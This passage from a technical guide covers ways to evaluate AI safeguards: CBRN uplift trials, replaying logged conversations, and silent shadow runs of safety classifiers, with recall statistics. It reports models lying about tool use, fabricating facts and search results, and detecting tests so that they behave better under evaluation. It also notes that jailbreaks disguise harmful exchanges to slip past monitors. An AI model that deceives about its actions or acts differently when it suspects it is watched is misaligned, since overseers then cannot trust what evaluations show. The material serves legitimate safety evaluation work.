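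In the largest study, Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only search, some had a model from the start, and others planned with search and then revised with the model. The researchers balanced the groups by experience with AI but do not describe the assignment as random. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

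| Trial | People | Search only | With AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | 1 of 5 succeeded at first attempt | 3 of 5 | No interval reported |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 6.6% completed all three tasks | 5.2% | Success rate 0.79 times as high (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | About 5% accuracy | About 17% | Odds 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
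| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Expert scores for each part of a plan | Expert scores for each part of a plan | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

The Los Alamos pilot is too small to establish whether AI made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The interval around Hong and colleagues' result is too wide to show that AI gave no uplift. With a success rate of 6.6% in the search-only group, it is compatible with a rate from about 2% to 17% in the AI group. The AI group got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. In that analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A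 modest benefit is therefore more plausible than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit on tasks that people could do at a computer. Success rates rose from about 5% to 17%, which is an increase by a factor of about three and a half; the figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Models working alone often did better, so these tasks mostly tested what the models knew. Laboratory work also depends on physical skill, and in Hong and colleagues' trial both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

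Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They concluded that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. But participants who didn't mention an obstacle may still have received less help than an unguarded model would have given. Without a group that used an unguarded model, the study can't show how much the safeguards prevented.

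The Amazon study shows that expert-level answers don't prove uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, but the plans did not meet the study's standard for material uplift over search alone. That standard required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon added safety training and updated its content filter, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This before-and-after comparison is useful, but passing a threshold doesn't show how large the change was, because a score could pass by falling from just above the threshold to just below it.

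### What people can do with search alone

Uplift depends as much on the search-only group as on the AI group. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed with search alone. Only 6.6% did, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The Los Alamos researchers, by contrast, concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since people without AI could mostly complete it, sometimes with an expert's help when they got stuck.

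Small changes in what the search-only group receives can also remove the effect. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper. The search-only group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so AI brought no measurable benefit. The researchers suspect that much of AI's help would have been in finding the paper.

Search engines now include AI summaries, so "search alone" has become an artificial condition. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and other AI tools on the participants' devices and network, while Zhang and colleagues told people to use a search tab without summaries. Such rules make the baseline clear, but it no longer matches what an ordinary person has at home. Comparison with a group without any AI shows what AI adds in total. To show what a new model adds to today's tools, the comparison group would need ordinary search.

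Some people assigned to use only search may secretly use the model, which lowers the measured uplift. Suppose 10% of people succeed with search and 40% with the model. If a fifth of the search-only group uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 16%, and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the search-only group admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring compliance and fixing the model version, because an update during a trial changes what the researchers are testing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed the same public model refusing more requests after an update.

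### When the test differs from real use

Trials have to simplify the path from asking an AI a question to causing harm. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory, so they did not test whether AI would help someone set one up or obtain materials. In Amazon's study, the experts had to guess whether the plans would work because nobody carried them out. The participants in these studies were volunteers, not people with a grudge and months to prepare. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

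These differences can bias the result either way. Novices may learn to use a model better over several months, and other people may build tools around it, so a trial at release could underestimate later uplift. But a trial in a well-equipped laboratory could overestimate uplift, because participants avoid obstacles that could stop a real attacker even with the model's help.

Trials can also take too long to inform a release decision. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the researchers behind Hong and colleagues' trial said that it cost $1.9 million and that four new leading models appeared while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do. This approach would be risky for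 a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not strengthen its safeguards after a bad result.

Matched pairs are quick enough to use before every release, but a model may recognise a test and behave more safely than it would with real users. Using the same prompts for both versions removes this error only if recognising the test changes both versions' behaviour equally. Suppose a safety-trained model gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests in real use but 5% in a test it recognises, while the version without safety training gives them to 60% in both settings. The test would show that the safeguard reduces harmful answers by 55 percentage points, but in real use it reduces them by 40.

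## Replaying past conversations with and without the safeguard

In a replay, an evaluator gives a new model or configuration conversations that people had with an earlier system, then grades its new answers. Models are less likely to recognise these conversations as a test than prompts written for one, and the results better show how often a safeguard matters in ordinary use, where most people ask for nothing dangerous.

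In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of how well replay predicts a new model's behaviour. They compared models, but an evaluator can adapt their method to test a safeguard.

### How the researchers made and checked a forecast

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use.
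2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. If someone asked about a tax form, got an answer and then asked about a deduction, the replay might stop at the question about the deduction.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. A grader checks the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grader's instructions.
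6. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

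### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI normally tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared how well replay and challenging prompts predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common. Across the three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses with challenging prompts were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the test could not detect a change. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and challenging prompts nine.

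Replay also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
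| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer could make a forecast without replaying anything, by assuming that each rate will stay the same as with the previous model. To compare the two methods, the researchers scored each forecast with

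−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. A lower score means that the observed number of failures was less surprising given the forecast. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study gives no evidence that it beats the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed this success.

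Replay forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer learns which rates changed only after release, so it cannot know beforehand which forecasts to trust.

The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors.

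| Version of the analysis | Replay against no change (p) | Replay against challenging prompts (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release were therefore not clearly better than even challenging prompts at predicting rates. The revision also made at least one forecast less accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it published a forecast equivalent to about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

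### Replaying a system against itself

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. The error might have come from a change in what users asked, or from differences between the replay and the real service.

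To separate these explanations, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from chance or from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspected the cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

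OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misconduct. Some error is inevitable even with a perfect setup, because failures are rare. If two identical systems produce k₁ and k₂ failures in samples of equal size, the ratio between their rates will fall within a factor of

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

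about 90% of the time. With 10 failures in each sample, the factor is 2.1. With 100 in each, it is 1.3. By this standard, chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but several of those for misconduct were too large.

OpenAI therefore now compares one replay with another. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, it replayed the same kind of traffic through both models instead of comparing a replay of the new model with real traffic from the old one. A flaw in the setup then cancels out if it affects both replays equally. OpenAI had also changed its replay setup so much that it could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Developers who want to check a forecast after release need to keep the old measuring procedure running.

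### Whether models recognise a replay

The researchers gave GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it was being tested, or discussion of how people might monitor or grade it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
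| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional evaluations were easy to spot because they used formats such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replays match the original traffic less closely for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff through two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. This could bias the comparison if Astra behaved better because it suspected a test more often. OpenAI checked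 this by leaving out every task in which either model expressed such a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, against 53% fewer on all tasks. That makes test recognition a less likely explanation, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

### Replaying conversations that involve tools

Coding agents are also harder to replay because their actions have consequences. If an agent deleted a folder during the original task, the new model might delete something valuable when the replay runs on live systems. But without working tools, it can't do the task.

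Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The second model could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the runs apart.

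In OpenAI's later tests, the judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The simulations may have become less realistic, but OpenAI had also switched from a judge based on GPT-5.4 to one based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at spotting them.

### Replay by outsiders

Independent evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations, so the OpenAI researchers tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Estimates from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

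In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. An outside evaluator could use this data to study ordinary chat, but it is of little use for judging a safeguard for coding agents.

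### Drift within a deployment

The researchers also tracked how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more while the same model was in use than between one model and the next, but the largest shifts occurred between models. Changes in what people asked could explain some of the weekly variation, but OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments while each model was in use.

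This drift makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose a chatbot gives 30, 22, 34 and 26 harmful replies per 100,000 in four successive weeks. The company then adds a filter, and the next week's rate is 21. That is 25% below the earlier average of 28, but the rate had fallen to 22 in the second week without a filter.

Replay avoids this problem by running the same conversations with and without the filter, so a change in what users ask affects both runs. The result still applies only to the mix of conversations in the sample. If the company replays conversations from January and fraudsters arrive in March, the estimate will be out of date. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods to even out seasonal variation, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

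### Running the same conversations with a safeguard on and off

To test a safeguard, an evaluator replays each conversation twice through the same model, once with the safeguard and once without it. This extends the study, which changed the model and did not compare runs with and without a safeguard. Using the original replies as the baseline would be easier than a second run, but a replay can differ greatly from the live service for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, as the 21-fold error on calculator hacking shows.

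OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol used this paired design, with a different model in each run. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the 54,218 tasks with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap of 39 is almost four standard errors even if no task was flagged with both models, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But as with o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the comparison doesn't show that any one safeguard caused the improvement.

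Existing safeguards also affect what the logs contain. If an old filter ended a conversation at the third message, nobody knows what the user would have written in the fourth. An evaluator who wants to know what happens without a filter must at least include the blocked messages in the sample, because leaving them out would remove many of the cases where a filter matters.

The earlier replies in each conversation also complicate the comparison, because the old system wrote them and a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Anthropic deliberately uses this tendency to test how its models handle suicide and self-harm, asking a newer model to continue real conversations in which older Claude models sometimes responded badly. Anthropic notes that this measures whether the model can recover, not how likely it is to respond well from the start. An evaluator testing new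 safety training could therefore report results separately for opening messages, where no earlier replies influence the model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of a fraud filter, an evaluator replays 100,000 conversations twice with the filter off and once with it on. Comparing the two runs with the filter off shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. A reply counts as harmful only if it reaches the user.

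| Outcome for each conversation | Filter off, then on | Filter off both times |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply in both runs | 84 | 140 |
| Harmful reply in the first run only | 116 | 60 |
| Harmful reply in the second run only | 36 | 55 |
| Harmful reply in neither run | 99,764 | 99,745 |
| Total harmful replies, first run | 200 | 200 |
| Total harmful replies, second run | 120 | 195 |

The filter reduces harmful replies from 200 to 120, a fall of 80 per 100,000, or 40%. The estimate depends only on the conversations whose outcome changed, which gives

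116 − 36 = 80, with a 95% interval of 80 ± 1.96 × √(116 + 36), or about 56 to 104.

If the evaluator had used a different 100,000 conversations for each run, the interval would have been wider, from about 45 to 115. Pairing narrows the interval because many of the same conversations produce harmful replies in both runs, and differences between conversations don't add to the error.

Some of the 116 harmful replies that disappeared with the filter on would have disappeared without it, because the model's answers are partly random. When the filter was off both times, 60 disappeared. The same randomness explains why 36 conversations had a harmful reply only with the filter on. In those conversations, the model happened to write something harmful the second time, and the filter missed it. Subtracting the 36 from the 116 corrects for this randomness. The same subtraction for the two runs without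 the filter gives 60 − 55 = 5, with an interval from about −16 to 26. This shows no sign of a difference between the runs, as expected, since the filter was off in both.

If the filter only blocks finished replies, the evaluator can remove this randomness by running the filter on the 200 harmful replies from the first run and counting how many it blocks. This method won't work for safety training, which changes what the model writes.

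Grader errors can distort the percentage even when they affect both runs equally. Suppose the grader counts 200 harmful replies without the filter and 120 with it, a fall of 40%, but the same 100 replies in each run are actually harmless. The true figures are 100 and 20, so the filter stopped 80% of the harmful replies. In a run of 100,000 replies, an error rate of one in 1,000 is enough to cause this, so the evaluator should have people check a sample of the flagged replies.

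The evaluator should also compare the replay with real traffic. If the live system without the filter gives 260 harmful replies per 100,000, the replay has produced too few. A 40% reduction from the live rate would mean 104 fewer harmful replies per 100,000, but only if the filter works equally well on the kinds of harmful reply that the replay failed to produce. If most of those missing replies involve tools that the replay imitated badly, the evaluator has little basis for assuming that it does.

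### What replay leaves out

The study replayed only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Later turns may matter more for a safeguard, though, because a user whose request is refused can reword it or go elsewhere.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If a company gives its chatbot access to email, fraudsters may ask it to send messages as well as write them, and earlier conversations won't contain such requests. The study covered four closely related models, so its results don't show how well replay would work after a change of that size.

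The researchers used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they could lead a replay to underestimate how many harmful replies a filter prevents, because people planning fraud may be less willing than others to share their data.

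Even a large replay will probably miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. For example, an evaluator could draw half the sample from the riskiest 1% of traffic, then give that half a weight of 1% when calculating the overall rate. This helps only if the evaluator can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

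## Running the safeguard silently on live traffic

Replay can't show how a safeguard would treat this week's users, because it relies on old conversations. In a shadow deployment, a company runs the new safeguard on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. It usually works like this:

1. A user sends a request, and the existing system answers as usual. The company sends a copy of the exchange (the request and the reply) to the new safeguard.
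2. The safeguard gives the exchange a score. The company stores the score and the decision that would have followed, such as blocking the reply.
3. The user receives the reply whatever the decision.
4. Graders label a sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges as harmful or harmless, without seeing the scores.
5. The evaluator uses the labels to choose a threshold, the score above which the safeguard will block, and checks it on later traffic.

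A shadow deployment checks the replies people are getting now, unlike a replay. All its users have the same experience, so an evaluator cannot compare the behaviour of two groups. A holdout allows that comparison because a randomly chosen group goes without a safeguard that is active for everyone else.

The main advantage of a silent run is that the model still replies in flagged exchanges, so the evaluator can read what each user got without the new safeguard. Once the safeguard is blocking, nobody finds out what the model would have replied. If the outcome being measured is the text of the reply, the silent run records Y(0), the outcome without the safeguard.

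### Why the threshold needs live traffic

A company could choose its threshold on a public dataset instead, but flag rates often change when the traffic does. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Both refused less than that on Anthropic's traffic, and one refused about half as much as the other. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection.

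At scale, a small error in a filter's expected false-positive rate creates a lot of extra work. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter meant to stop 1% of legitimate emails, which would send 500 a day to human analysts. If the real rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750.

Silent running can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as the same descriptive sentence appearing again and again. On its first silent run, the program flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, a false alarm it would have repeated every day. The developers corrected the rule that day and ran the checker silently for another 26 days, and it flagged nothing. That is good evidence that they had fixed the false alarm but little evidence about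 recall, since a checker that had stopped working would also have flagged nothing.

### Anthropic's run in December 2025

Anthropic ran its newest classifier system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. First, a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes. Exchanges that score high enough go to a second classifier built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with weights of 55% for the probe and 45% for the second classifier.

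The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. About 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore have gone through.

The escalation rate matters because the second classifier uses the most computing power, and it had to run on only about one exchange in 18. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for a system protecting Claude Opus 4. The flag rate shows how often the system would have interrupted someone. Neither rate measures harm prevented, because a classifier could flag 0.05% of queries and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

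Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on "harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The two match only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. In that case the system caught very few dangerous requests that month, perhaps because there were very few to catch. In their report of the run, Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flagged queries were harmful. Their evidence of protection comes from red teaming, where about 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk vulnerability.

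### Estimating recall from labelled samples

A silent run needs labels before it can provide evidence about protection. In an invented example, a filter silently checks 10 million exchanges in a month and flags 5,000, the same rate as in Anthropic's run. Graders count an exchange as harmful only if the model's reply gives dangerous help. This excludes requests the model refused, which could otherwise make the filter look more useful than it is. The monitors tested in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* were better at catching requests the model refused than ones it answered.

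| | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 400 | 60 | 750 |
| Not flagged | 9,995,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 500 |

The filter caught about 750 harmful exchanges and missed about 500, so its estimated recall is

750 / (750 + 500) = 60%.

The estimate of 750 caught is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 590 to 940. The estimate of 500 missed is based on a single exchange. If the graders had found none, the estimated recall would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 43%. When a sample contains one case, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Each case in the sample represents about 500 in the traffic, so the filter could have missed anywhere from 13 to 2,800. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 98%, even if it caught exactly 750.

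Labelling more exchanges at random would solve this only slowly. At a minute each, the 20,000 labels already take one person about two months of full-time work. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about 20%, graders would have to find 100 of them, which would take around 2 million labels. An AI grader could label the exchanges instead, but with cases this rare, its errors could easily outnumber the real cases.

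A better method is the weighted sampling that the OpenAI researchers suggested for replay, using the filter's recorded scores to identify risky exchanges. Harmful exchanges that the filter missed probably scored higher than ordinary conversation, so graders should sample most heavily just below the threshold. The table shows what graders might find with the same 20,000 labels if they used a fifth of them on the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged exchanges.

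| Score of unflagged exchanges | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 100,000 | 4,000 | 18 | 450 |
| All the rest | 9,895,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each case found in the top band now represents only 25 cases, and the interval for that band runs from about 270 to 710. If the rest of the traffic contains no harmful exchanges, recall is between 51% and 74%, a much narrower range than 21% to 98%.

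This kind of sampling works even when the scores are poor. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes it for online platforms, notes that a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide what counts as a violation. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the gain in precision for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. The researchers drew samples 1,000 times by each method, and the spread of the recall estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with sampling by score.

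The weak point in the filter example is its assumption about the rest of the traffic. Finding no harmful exchanges in a sample of 16,000 low-scoring ones is still compatible with as many as 2,300 among all 9.9 million, which would bring recall back down to about 22%. Sampling by score has ruled out a recall near 98%, but it rules out the lowest estimates only if we assume that harmful exchanges rarely get low scores. That assumption may fail because jailbreaks are attempts to make a harmful exchange look innocent.

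Evaluators can test that assumption by running a different kind of classifier on some of the low-scoring traffic and labeling the exchanges it rates most suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier agreed less about which red-team exchanges were dangerous than two external classifiers did. Using a probe and an external classifier together would therefore give a better chance of finding exchanges that one of them misses, though any that both miss would remain undetected.

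### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals test AI in much the same way and call it a silent trial. The software processes new patients' data, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial of EAGLE, a model that predicts from images of lung tumours whether they have a mutation in the EGFR gene. Doctors need to know this before choosing the first drug. A rapid test takes about two days and uses up scarce tissue, and full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks. EAGLE's predictions were available in a median of 44 minutes.

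The researchers wanted to skip the rapid test whenever EAGLE was confident. They used earlier patients' samples to choose three pairs of thresholds. Scores below the lower threshold would count as negative, and scores above the upper one as positive. From May to August 2024, they ran EAGLE silently at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and analysed 197 new samples. The earlier samples had suggested that the hospital could skip 43% of rapid tests with the loosest thresholds and 25% with the strictest. In the silent trial, the figures were 43% and 18%. Of the samples that EAGLE and the rapid test together would have called negative, 96–97% had no mutation, compared with about 95% for the rapid test alone in the hospital's records.

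These numbers are much firmer than the filter's recall, for two reasons. First, sequencing showed whether each analysed sample had a mutation, whatever EAGLE had predicted, so the researchers could count EAGLE's misses instead of extrapolating from a few. No laboratory test can similarly establish what a chatbot user intended. Second, mutations are common. The rapid test's accuracy figures imply that more than a third of the hospital's samples had one, whereas only about one exchange in 8,000 was harmful in the filter example.

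Many silent trials in medicine also lack such a clear answer. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025 that met their criteria. Nearly all reported technical scores such as precision and recall, but far fewer described checking the software's output against the patients' actual clinical condition. In *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022), the model predicted whether a swollen kidney was obstructed, and the researchers counted it as obstructed if the patient had surgery. But surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. Hiding the predictions at least prevented them from influencing those decisions and becoming self-fulfilling.

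Even EAGLE's trial does not show whether patients would live longer. Campanella and colleagues write that finding out requires a trial in which doctors act on the predictions.

### Shadow running in cars

Engineers do the same with driving software. *EDGAR* (2023), which describes a research car, calls this "ghost mode". The sensors and computers are on, but they are electronically disconnected from the steering, brakes and accelerator. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with being the first to propose it explicitly for mass-produced cars, as a way of choosing which driving data to collect.

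*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained a small network to drive in simulation and then put it in a real car, limited to 15 km/h in the first tests. During training, two other modules assessed the risk of each situation and rewarded the network accordingly. The researchers ran these modules silently in the real car, on live sensor data, to see whether their risk assessments matched the car's behaviour.

Those modules only make assessments, so running them silently doesn't distort their input. Software that would control the car is different. If it would have braked two seconds before the human driver did, the car would have been somewhere else from then on, and the rest of the recording shows a situation the software would not have been in.

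*WorkIng* (2026) gives an example of what this hides. The researchers compared two driving programs on roads with construction work, first against recordings and then in a simulator that responded to the programs' choices. In the simulator, one program made more progress by driving aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. The recordings could not have shown this trade-off, because the car in a recording always covers the same route.

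### When the safeguard starts to block

A safeguard for a chatbot is closer to the steering software than to EAGLE, because blocking a message changes the rest of the conversation, whereas predicting something about a tumour doesn't change the tumour. If a silent filter flags a user's third message, the user doesn't find out and may send four more that it also flags, which leaves five flags in the log. With the filter on, there might have been one flag, if the user gave up, or a dozen, if the user kept rewording. It's therefore safer to count each flagged conversation once, at its first flag, and to treat everything after that as a record of what happens without the filter.

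The attackers in the traffic also have no reason to adapt to a filter that never blocks them, so recall from a silent run describes single attempts by people who aren't trying to get past the filter. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being stopped, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries three times has a 78% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so that chance could be higher if the person learns from each refusal, or lower if they keep making the same mistake. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) lists adaptation by attackers among the reasons a safety classifier's decisions get worse after deployment, so the evaluator should expect to have to measure recall again.

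### How long to keep watching

In the filter example, about 750 people (fewer if some were repeat users) received dangerous help during a month when the company was running software that detected it. This is the main objection to silent running, and it gets stronger the longer the run lasts.

The defence for not blocking is that the company doesn't yet know whether blocking would do more good than harm. Only 15% of the filter's flags were right, so blocking would also have stopped about 4,250 harmless exchanges, some perhaps from nurses or safety engineers with urgent questions. Medical researchers have a related standard called equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, warns that silent deployment makes this standard and informed consent harder to apply,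 because researchers may be withholding information that doctors could have acted on. This was a minor concern in EAGLE's trial, since every patient still got the usual tests. Someone a chatbot user might harm has no such backup and hasn't been asked for consent.

Uncertainty justifies a silent run only while the run is reducing it, and some estimates become reliable much sooner than others. The filter flags about 170 exchanges a day, so chance alone would leave its flag rate uncertain by about 15% after one day and 3% after a month. The graders would have enough flagged exchanges within three days to estimate precision, which takes 400. A week or two would cover both weekdays and weekends and would probably expose most systematic false alarms like the star ratings. Longer runs can still catch seasonal problems, such as false alarms on chemistry questions during exam season.

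Recall is still uncertain, but that's a poor reason to delay switching on the filter. The range from 21% to 98% is wide because the graders have read few exchanges, and they can read more from the same log after blocking starts. They can also sample new traffic, since exchanges the filter misses go through whether or not it is blocking. The only data they lose once blocking starts are the replies to newly flagged requests.

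The company can also switch the safeguard on in stages. If graders find that nearly all exchanges with very high scores are harmful, it can start blocking those in the first week and keep watching the doubtful ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training software by trial and error, recommends a similar order for systems where mistakes are dangerous. Engineers first run the system silently, then give it control over a small share of cases, and deploy it fully only after they have tested how to reverse the deployment.

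If an older safeguard exists, the company can leave it on during the silent run so that users and the public keep their existing protection. The evaluator then learns what the upgrade would add. Suppose both filters flag the same 400 harmful requests, the new one alone flags another 350, and the old one alone flags 50. Replacing the old filter would catch 300 more harmful requests. Running both would catch 350 more, but would also produce both filters' false alarms.

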